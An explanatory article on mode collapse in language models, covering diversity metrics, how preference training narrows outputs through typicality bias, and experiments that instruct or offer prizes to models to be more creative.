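# Does asking or paying a language model to be original restore the diversity of its outputs?

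## How a model produces an answer, and two ways to score originality

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give much the same answer when many people make the same open-ended request. Researchers call this concentration on a few of many acceptable answers mode collapse. One possible remedy is to ask the model to be original, and some researchers have also promised it money. Whether this works depends on what is measured, because individual answers can become more original while the answers as a group remain similar to each other.

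Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sent the request "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times to each of 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had another model label what each reply compared time to. Of the 750 replies, 604 used a river. A river is a reasonable image for time, so a reader would notice the sameness only by comparing replies. Pickpockets, weavers, glaciers and candles also appeared, but mostly in replies from five models that tended to offer several metaphors instead of one. Among the 617 replies that contained a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

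### From a prompt to an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. The token joins the text and the step repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

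$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt form the model's output distribution. If river metaphors have 80% of the probability, ten independent draws will include eight of them on average, and all ten will be river metaphors about one time in nine.

Temperature is a setting that changes the token probabilities before the model draws a token. Each probability is raised to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the only possible tokens are "river", with probability 0.8, and "thief", with 0.2. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At temperature 2 the probabilities become roughly 0.67 and 0.33, and at 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06. Their order never changes, so "river" stays the most likely token at any temperature. A high temperature makes unusual but sensible tokens more likely,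 but it does the same for nonsense. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) found that at temperature 2.0 about one word in seven from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was gibberish.

An instruction instead changes $x$, and the model then computes new probabilities, in which "river" may no longer have the highest probability. The instruction can go in the user's message or in the system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation. A common default system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant."

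The output distribution also depends on training. A base model has learned only to predict text. An aligned model has also been fine-tuned (trained further) to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer, or that a reward model (a second model that predicts such preferences) scores highly. Chatbots run on aligned models, and several studies attribute part of the sameness in outputs to fine-tuning.

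### Rating one answer

An individual rating is a score for the originality or creativity of one answer judged by itself. People can give these ratings. Dong and Yakura, for example, asked 351 evaluators to rate metaphors that people had written with or without AI. The evaluators scored novelty, surprise, aptness and the quality of the accompanying explanation, and were not told which writers had used a model.

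The automatic alternative counts an answer as original when its embedding is far from that of its prompt. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most studies measure embedding distance as 1 minus this similarity.

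Psychologists' creativity tests suit this kind of scoring because they keep answers short and uniform. The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of a common object, as in "Create a list of creative alternative uses for a bottle", an example from *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, scored each use by its embedding distance from the object, so using a bottle to hold water should score low and using it as a rolling pin should score higher. They cite earlier work in which such scores closely matched human rankings. However, an irrelevant answer is also far from the prompt. Hou and colleagues treat quality as a separate dimension because otherwise random words would look very creative.

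The Divergent Association Task is to list ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible. A reply might begin "volcano, violin, democracy, carpet, bacteria". Its score is the average embedding distance over all pairs of words in the list. Because every pair comes from the same reply, the score is an individual rating for the question at hand, although Hou and colleagues classify it under diversity. A model that returned one excellent list a thousand times would score as well as a model that returned a thousand different excellent lists.

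*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to that. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, beat the average of 100,000 people on the task, yet 70% of its lists contained "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant". The later GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. The word people chose most often, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists.

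Other studies have also found high individual ratings. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviews the literature up to June 2026 and finds that models score above the human average on tests of this kind in most independent comparisons. The advantage depends partly on how many ideas a model lists, and the best human performers still score higher than the models.

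### Measuring a pool

Pool diversity is how much a set of answers to the same request differ from one another. It needs at least two answers. The usual measure is mean pairwise cosine distance. Give each of $N$ answers a vector $\mathbf{z}_i$ of length 1, so that the product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity. Then the measure, which *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) applies to research ideas, is 1 minus the average similarity of two answers:

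$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbf{z}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_j$$

The sum pairs each answer with every other answer, which gives $N(N-1)$ terms, and dividing by that number gives their average. $D$ is 0 when all the vectors are identical and grows as they spread out.

Similarity to the centroid starts from an average answer instead. For each answer one averages the vectors of all the others, measures how close the answer lies to that average, and then takes the mean over the pool:

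$$\mathbf{c}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{z}_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{c}_i)$$

A higher $S$ means less diversity. Doshi and Hauser used this measure in a much-cited 2024 experiment on stories that people wrote with AI-generated ideas, and Dong and Yakura use it too. Values of $S$ and $D$ are not directly comparable. For example, in a large pool where every pair has similarity 0.49, $D$ is 0.51 and $S$ is about 0.70, the square root of 0.49.

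The choice of measure can change how large a gap looks. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ideas from people and from models at default settings. In standard deviations, the gap was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large with the centroid measure as with measures that sort the ideas into categories.

The average distance $D$ also hides how the answers in a pool are spread out. If a pool contains nine river metaphors, each 0.1 from the others, and one thief metaphor 0.3 from every river metaphor, $D$ is 0.14. A pool of ten river metaphors that all lie 0.14 apart has the same $D$ but contains one idea instead of two. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) supplements the mean with several other measures, including the average distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour, which reveals near-duplicates even when $D$ is large.

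Counting ideas is more direct. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, draw $k$ answers, merge those that amount to the same thing, and count what is left:

$$\text{distinct}_k = \left|\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}\right|$$

where $c_i$ is the group to which answer $i$ belongs. Two answers fall into different groups only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names adds nothing. Out of ten answers at temperature 1, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct ones on average. The count has its own sources of error. A trained classifier does the merging, and it agreed with human judgement on 79% of 100 test pairs. The result also cannot exceed $k$, which makes counts from samples of different sizes hard to compare.

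Embedding scores mean little without a reference point. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 answers per query from each of 25 models and found an average pairwise similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole collection. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that two answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ (a river and a thief, for example), because they share a topic, a length and a register. This explains part of the apparent collapse but not all of it, since the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) raises a related problem with the 0.2 fall in average similarity between GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, which indicates some increase in diversity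 but has no clear practical meaning beyond that.

Variety in wording is an even poorer guide to variety in ideas. "Time is a river that never turns back" and "the hours are a current, and we are driftwood" share almost no words but make the same comparison. Because a model samples tokens, it can vary its phrasing at every step and still produce the same image. Embeddings are meant to capture meaning regardless of wording, but they do so imperfectly. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts, the embedding spread widened with no significant rise in the number of ideas. Shared words also push embeddings closer together, and the models in Wenger and Kenett's study shared many more words than the people did. Wenger and Kenett therefore repeated the comparison on one-word uses alone. The models' answers were still closer to each other than the people's were, but by a smaller margin.

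### Whose answers are in the pool

Studies of "AI homogeneity" compare pools of answers from three different sources. Jiang and colleagues' figure of 79% and Zhang and colleagues' count both describe repeated answers from one model. These results matter most to someone who asks for ten ideas and wants ten different ones.

Other studies collect single answers from several models. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (PNAS Nexus, March 2026), Wenger and Kenett compared seven models from seven makers with 102 people. On the Alternative Uses Task, the models and the people had nearly the same average individual rating (0.711 and 0.696). But the models' answers were more alike, with a mean pairwise distance of 0.459, compared with 0.738 among the people, when each participant's whole list of uses for an object counted as one answer. Newer models do not appear to have closed the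 gap. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The distance between models of different makers fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest.

A pool can also contain work by many people who use a model. In Dong and Yakura's study, writers produced more similar metaphors when a model supplied the ideas, although evaluators rated those metaphors higher individually. Writers who thought up their own metaphor and used the model only to help explain it produced metaphors about as varied as those of writers without AI, but their explanations became more similar in style.

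A result for one kind of pool does not carry over to another. Schaeffer and colleagues borrow an illustration from ecology in which two forests contain the same 50 species. In one forest every plot holds all 50, while in the other each plot holds a single species. Counting species across the whole forest gives 50 in both cases. Similarly, each model might repeat itself while different models repeat different things, or each might produce the same wide range of answers as the others. An instruction to be original could make one model's answers more varied without changing how much the models differ from each other.

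The question about instructions and rewards therefore has two parts. Does telling a model to be imaginative, or offering it a reward, raise pool diversity at all? And if so, how far does it move the pool toward a reference, either people who answer the same request or the base model before fine-tuning? With mean pairwise distance the second part comes down to a fraction:

$$\frac{D_{\text{instructed}} - D_{\text{default}}}{D_{\text{reference}} - D_{\text{default}}}$$

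It is 0 if the instruction does nothing and 1 if it closes the gap. All three terms must come from the same embedding model and the same kind of pool, and the answers must still make sense, because gibberish also raises $D$. Human reference answers have become hard to collect. Wenger and Kenett dropped 12 of their 114 recruits as suspected bots, and Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small pilot because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

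## How fine-tuning narrows what a model says

Researchers can judge a model's diversity against human answers or against the base model, the version from before fine-tuning. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, they can often run the base model and the finished one and compare their answers. In most of these comparisons, fine-tuning narrows the range of answers, but researchers disagree about which stage of training causes this and how much of the lost range was worth having.

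Fine-tuning usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate example answers to requests. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's choices scores the answers. The mathematical account of the narrowing applies to preference training.

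### What preference training aims at

Preference training balances a high reward against staying close to a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. For a prompt $x$, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the new model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for the answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Without that penalty, the best strategy would be to always give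 the highest-scoring answer.

At the optimum, no shift of probability from one answer to another can improve the total. This requires $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to"; dividing by a constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. A difference of $3\beta$ raises them by a factor of about 20.

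Two answers with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. If the reference model tells one joke twice as often as another and both are equally good, the optimal model does the same. An accurate reward therefore makes bad answers rarer without changing the balance among equally good ones. Mode collapse among equally good answers requires a reward that favours some of them for a reason other than quality. When $\beta$ is small, even a small error in the reward model can cause this collapse, because the formula divides the error by $\beta$ before exponentiating it.

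### A preference for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters supply such a reason. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. Raters who share these tendencies will choose the more conventional of two equally good answers, which is what typicality bias means. The proposed reward, written here without $x$ and $y$ for brevity, has a term for it:

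$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \epsilon$$

The first term is how good the answer really is. The second stands for familiarity, on the reasoning that a base model has learned from an enormous amount of text which answers are common, and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to it. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it affects all answers equally and drops out. Putting this reward into the optimum turns $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} / \beta)$ into $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and the result is

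$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ stands for $1 + \alpha/\beta$. The exponential factor is the same for all equally good answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$. Without typicality bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and these relative probabilities don't change. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ larger than 1, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the effect.

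Suppose the base model knows four equally good jokes about coffee, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so that $\gamma$ is 3. Cubing the four base probabilities gives numbers that add up to 0.1, and dividing by 0.1 gives the new probabilities:

| | Base probability | Cubed | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| Joke B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| Joke C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
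| Joke D | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The chance that two people who ask separately hear the same joke is the sum of the squared probabilities, and it rises from 30% to 49%. One divided by that sum is the effective number of jokes, which falls from 3.3 to 2.0. This is the number of equally likely jokes that would give the same chance of a match. Joke D has almost disappeared, even though it was as good as joke A.

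Temperature works the same way. A $\gamma$ of 3 is like a temperature of one third, except that $\gamma$ acts on whole answers and training has built it into the model.

To test whether raters have this bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that is more probable under a base model tends to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ is 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

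This is good evidence that $\alpha$ is positive in that dataset, but weaker evidence about the size of $\gamma$. The estimate uses log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 cannot be used directly in $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more helpful and more probable than a muddled one with the same facts, so some of the measured bias could be a fair reward for clarity. Using the estimate for jokes and stories, where correctness hardly applies, is an extrapolation.

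The paper, which proposes a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities, presents typicality bias as an addition to earlier explanations. One of these is that a single reward model cannot represent people who want different things. Solving that problem would not remove the bias, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their preference for familiar text. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help either.

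### Models before and after fine-tuning

An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF and with best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the earlier paper's summarisation experiments, which used models with 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, both in wording and in embedding distance. Summaries of the same text have to be somewhat alike, so a loss of variety is harder to show in this task.

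Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing in the token probabilities themselves. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. For answers of $N$ tokens it is

$$B(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the output distribution, the average of $-\log P(y \mid x)$ over the model's answers. If a model chose among four equally likely tokens at every step, $B$ would be 4. If it were always certain of the next token, $B$ would be 1.

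They drew 50 answers per prompt from base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, two model families from Meta, on tasks from exam questions to story writing. Overall, the aligned versions had branching factors two to five times lower. At the start of an answer the gap could reach a factor of ten, for instance 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned model. If those values held for the first three tokens, the base model would have about 1,700 plausible openings and the aligned model fewer than two. Alignment also affected the branching factor far more than the model's size, its generation or the detail in the prompt did.

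Text also becomes more predictable as it goes on, even without fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues replaced the opening of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Fine-tuning changes how narrow the range of continuations is at the start and how fast it shrinks.

The branching factor counts tokens, though, so it reflects variety in wording as well as in ideas. Base models may also score high partly because their outputs stray from the request.

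The same study complicates the typicality account, because supervised fine-tuning, which involves no comparisons between answers, often narrowed outputs more than preference training did. The study tested OLMo 2, a model family whose intermediate versions are public. On story writing with the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3%, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO made the larger cut, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. In another set of released models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training lowered it only to 2.17. A variant of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers avoided part of the loss.

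Typicality bias cannot explain any narrowing that happens before people compare answers. *Verbalized Sampling* lists other causes at that stage, such as overfitting to the example answers and the rigid templates that mark the turns of a chat. Yang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to begin in a certain style, and that this opening leaves few likely continuations, as it would for the base model. They tested this by having a smaller aligned model supply single words wherever a base model was unsure as it wrote. Most of these words came early in the text, and the base model's branching factor dropped. This suggests, but does not prove, that the base model's range may survive in an aligned model's weights.

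Supervised fine-tuning does not always leave a model's answers too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the diversity of a model's answers with that of a target set of texts. Depending on the model and the dataset, the answers can be too similar or too varied, and fine-tuning on the target texts can correct either error. This is compatible with the fall in branching factor, which is relative to the base model rather than the target texts. If the base model's answers were too varied, fine-tuning can narrow them and still leave them as varied as the target texts.

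Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared models with people to test whether a model can stand in for a population whose members think differently, rather than for one person who answers unpredictably. In one task, they asked 150 simulated people twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Real participants in an earlier experiment had differed more from each other than from their own previous answers. The study measures diversity by the size of that gap, which averaged 15.82 among people on a scale of perceived colour difference. Randomness alone does not raise the measure much, because simulated people who pick colours at random differ from their own previous answers as much as from each other.

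The other task was to make judgements such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering model then estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of a word. Among people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

Murthy and colleagues simulated different people either by raising the temperature, to as high as 2.0, or by beginning the prompt with a persona that specified race, gender, home town, age and occupation. As controls, they tried unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and the same sentences with the words scrambled. None of the ten models came close to human diversity. In most comparisons, models with preference training were less diverse than counterparts built on the same base model without it.

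In some pairs, different organisations had fine-tuned the two models, so the training data probably differed in other ways too. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from AI feedback, so the result is not direct evidence about the taste of human raters.

### Finished models compared with each other

Sharpening can also make different models more alike. Suppose a second base model tells the same four jokes but with the middle two probabilities swapped, giving 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Before fine-tuning, the two models tell the same joke 29% of the time. With a $\gamma$ of 3 for both, this rises to 45%, because both move toward joke A. Models trained on overlapping text could easily share a most likely output.

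Plenty of evidence shows that finished models resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, reached 0.81. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family returned the same nine words.

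Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and found that the 50 most similar to one another came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct style of answer, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers would come from about 22 models. The models' answers therefore overlap considerably, but the models remain distinguishable.

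These figures do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, since they lack a matched comparison with the base versions. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes, but most companies do not disclose enough to check. Their best-known example, the metaphor for time, is also extreme. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models, time produced the most repetition within each model. They also note that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that uses the image constantly could be faithfully reproducing human habits rather than collapsing onto the most typical answer.

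The three-year trend toward more similar answers is ambiguous in the same way. Patel and colleagues, who found that models' answers to the Alternative Uses Task have grown more alike, also ran Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests. The average distance between models of different makers on those requests fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which models represented each maker, and the distance fell every time in both tasks. But newer models differ from older ones in their data and architecture as well as their fine-tuning, so we can't attribute the trend to any one of these. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show whether individual models now repeat themselves more.

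### When only good answers count

Shypula and colleagues object that diversity is useless if the answers are bad. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the share of $K$ answers that are both acceptable and different in meaning:

$$\text{Div} = \frac{\left|\{S(g) : V(g) = 1\}\right|}{K}$$

where $V(g)$ is 1 if answer $g$ passes a quality test and 0 otherwise, and $S(g)$ is its meaning. The bars count the distinct meanings among the answers that pass.

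Diversity among working outputs is easy to measure when the outputs are computer programs. Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 prompts that specified a program's input but not what the program should do with it, and had each model write 32 programs per prompt. They counted a program as working if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs as equivalent if their results were identical on all of those inputs. By this measure, fine-tuned models were more diverse than base models, and preference-trained models were more diverse than models with only supervised fine-tuning. Embedding distance, which ignores whether a program works, gave the opposite ranking.

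They repeated the comparison with 100 creative writing prompts. Here GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, and the distance between two stories was

$$d(g, g') = V(g)\, V(g')\,\big(1 - \text{Sim}(g, g')\big)$$

with quality now on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, preference training lowered diversity by 2.39 standard deviations when the measure left out quality, and raised it by 1.54 when quality was included. The stories and the judge were the same in both cases.

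The two results are compatible because the formula for the optimum has two factors. The factor $\exp(r_{\text{true}}/\beta)$ moves probability from bad answers to good ones, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$ concentrates it on the most typical of the good ones. Which factor matters more depends on how often the model fails without preference training.

In the four-joke example, ten replies from the preference-trained model contain 2.6 different jokes on average. Ten replies from the base model would contain 3.5 if every reply told one of the four jokes. But if 80% of its replies rambled without telling a joke, and the rest told the four jokes in the same 4:3:2:1 proportions, ten replies would contain only 1.5. The base model's jokes would still be more evenly spread, but a user would see fewer different jokes. The two models would give about the same number of different jokes if half of the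 base model's replies contained no joke.

Shypula and colleagues confirmed this explanation for code. Among programs that ran, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than models with supervised fine-tuning. But the preference-trained models produced so many more working programs that they still had more different ones in total.

For creative writing there is no such check, so the result depends more on the measure. The formula multiplies the quality scores of both stories, so doubling every score quadruples the distances even if the stories are no less alike. The judge's scores could also have their own typicality bias. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of a large set of answers, and found that language models used as judges agreed less with the human raters on answers the raters disagreed about. Such scores are therefore least reliable for unusual stories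 that some readers love and others dislike.

The objection is strongest against trying to restore a base model's raw diversity, because part of that diversity consists of failed answers, and bringing them back would not be an improvement. It is weaker when someone asks a current chatbot for ten metaphors. Nearly all ten will be acceptable, so there is little quality left to gain, and repetition limits how many different ideas the user gets.

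## Experiments that tell or pay a model to be imaginative

The best-known test of creative instructions is part of Wenger and Kenett's comparison of language models with people. They found that seven models gave more similar answers to the Alternative Uses Task than 102 people did, then tried to make the models' answers more varied by changing the instructions. The strongest instruction included a promise of $200. The models' answers did become more varied, but under every instruction they remained much more alike than the people's.

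### Four system prompts and a prize

The seven models, all from 2024, were Jamba 1.5 Large, Gemini 1.5, Command R Plus, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Phi-3 Medium. Each model listed up to ten uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. The request stayed the same while the system prompt changed:

- The baseline was the common default, "You are a helpful assistant."
- The "more creative" prompt described a creative assistant that always shows imaginative, outside-the-box thinking.
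- The "very creative" prompt added that the assistant was about to take a creativity assessment, that its answers should be as novel, original and bold as possible, and that the highest score would earn $200.
- The "not creative" prompt described a robot assistant whose answers are "unoriginal, bland, and soulless". It also announced an assessment, and asked for answers as generic as possible.

The models received no money, so the promised prize was only more text in the prompt.

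The January 2025 preprint gives these averages. The last column shows the fraction by which each prompt closed the gap between the baseline and the people.

| System prompt | Individual originality | Pool diversity | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.711 | 0.459 | 0% |
| More creative | 0.733 | 0.503 | 16% |
| Very creative, with prize | 0.754 | 0.576 | 42% |
| Not creative | 0.702 | 0.492 | 12% |
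| People | 0.695 | 0.738 | 100% |

For the prompt with the prize, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.576 - 0.459}{0.738 - 0.459} = \frac{0.117}{0.279} \approx 0.42$$

The strongest prompt raised pool diversity by a quarter but closed less than half of the gap. Individual originality rose by 6%, from an average that was already slightly above the people's.

Accounts of the March 2026 PNAS Nexus article make the effect sound smaller. According to Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, encouraging creativity in the system prompt "only slightly increased" the variability of the answers. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, writes that such prompts "completely failed to fix" the uniformity. Neither account gives figures for the prompts. The rise from 0.459 to 0.576 seems more than slight, though both accounts are right that the models remained more alike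 than the people.

The prompt that asked for bland answers closed 12% of the gap, three quarters as much as the plain request for imagination. This is puzzling, because if the word "imaginative" spread the answers out, a request for the opposite should have drawn them together. Perhaps any change from the default system prompt disrupts patterns that the models share, or perhaps the models differ in what they produce when asked for something generic. A neutral control could separate these explanations. Murthy and colleagues used one when they put unrelated Wikipedia sentences before their questions, but Wenger and Kenett's four prompts include nothing similar.

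The design also can't isolate the effect of the prize money. The "very creative" prompt differs from the "more creative" one in three ways: it announces a test, demands novelty and boldness, and offers a prize. Any of these, alone or in combination, could account for the further rise of 0.073. Separating their effects would take eight prompts, one for each way of including or leaving out the three parts.

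### Weaknesses in the comparison

People were asked for "creative uses" of each object, while models in the baseline condition were asked only for uses. The "more creative" prompt is therefore arguably a fairer starting point. Measured from there, the prompt with the prize closed 31% of the remaining gap, and the models were still well below the people.

The originality score, an embedding distance from the object, responds to more than ideas. It is a weighted average over the words of an answer:

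$$O = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j \cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{object}}, \mathbf{v}_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the vector of word $j$, and the weight $w_j$ is larger for words that are rare in the collection. "Comb hair" and "comb a marionette's wig" are nearly the same use for a fork, but the second could score higher because "marionette" is rare and far from "fork". A model told to be bold could therefore raise its score by using more colourful words, without producing a better idea.

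Models told to be as generic and unoriginal as possible scored 0.702, which was not significantly different from the 0.695 scored by people trying to be creative. Either the models largely failed to follow the instruction, or the score does not reflect a difference that a human reader would notice at once.

The format of the answers also affected the scores. An earlier version of the request asked for "short sentences or phrases" and gave three examples, which made the models' answers wordier than people's. Individual originality was 0.744 and pool diversity 0.427 under that version, compared with 0.711 and 0.459 under the final version, which allowed single words. This change in format moved the originality score more than the "more creative" prompt did. The comparison of system prompts has no separate control for length. If the creative prompts produced longer answers, some of the measured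 rise in originality may be due to length, and the true rise in diversity may be larger than measured.

The gap also depends on format. On one-word uses alone it was half as large, with pool diversity at 0.708 for the default models and 0.850 for the people. Wenger and Kenett did not test the system prompts on one-word uses, so the 42% figure might be different there.

The statistics make the results look more certain than they are. Seven models form 21 pairs, and each model belongs to six of them. Suppose a new system prompt made one model answer strangely, moving it 0.2 further from each of the others, and changed nothing else. The average distance would rise by

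$$\frac{6 \times 0.2}{21} \approx 0.057$$

which is more than the whole effect of the "more creative" prompt. For one model to produce the effect of the prompt with the prize, it would have to move about 0.41 away from all the others, which is much less plausible. The significance tests, however, treat the distances as if they were independent observations. This gives a probability of about $10^{-28}$ that chance explains the difference between the people and the models with the prize, a number nobody should take literally. The difference itself is large enough that a more careful test would probably confirm it. No test compares the prompts with one another, so the smaller differences, including the one for the bland prompt, could be noise.

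Because the pool combines different models, these results apply to a group of people who use different chatbots. They don't show whether one person who keeps asking the same chatbot would get varied answers, since a prompt could lead each model to repeat one strange use that differs from the other models'.

Wenger and Kenett also tried raising the temperature. According to Dolan, the answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish that no longer met the request. The creative prompts have an advantage over raising the temperature if their answers remained usable.

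### A tip by itself

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of offering money. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, compared 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for new products that would sell to college students for less than $50. With most prompts, GPT-4 wrote 100 ideas in each of ten separate sessions. The researchers then averaged the cosine similarity of every pair of ideas within each list. For comparison, they used 100 ideas drawn at random from those that Wharton MBA students had submitted individually.

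One prompt added a sentence to the end of the basic request: "I will tip you $200 for truly novel ideas." Average similarity fell from 0.377 to 0.374 (lower means more diverse). The students' ideas had an average similarity of 0.243, so the tip closed about 2% of the gap. Meincke and colleagues found that differences between prompts were statistically significant only if they were at least about 0.01, three times the difference the tip made.

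| Prompt | Average similarity | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Write a list, revise it, then describe each idea | 0.255 | 91% |
| "You are an extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 | 22% |
| "You are an AI" | 0.359 | 13% |
| Plea from a user who fears being fired | 0.370 | 5% |
| $200 tip for truly novel ideas | 0.374 | 2% |
| Threat to turn the model off | 0.375 | 1% |
| Basic request | 0.377 | 0% |
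| "You are the most boring person alive" | 0.383 | −4% |
| Entrepreneur, without "extremely creative" | 0.406 | −22% |
| Students | 0.243 | 100% |

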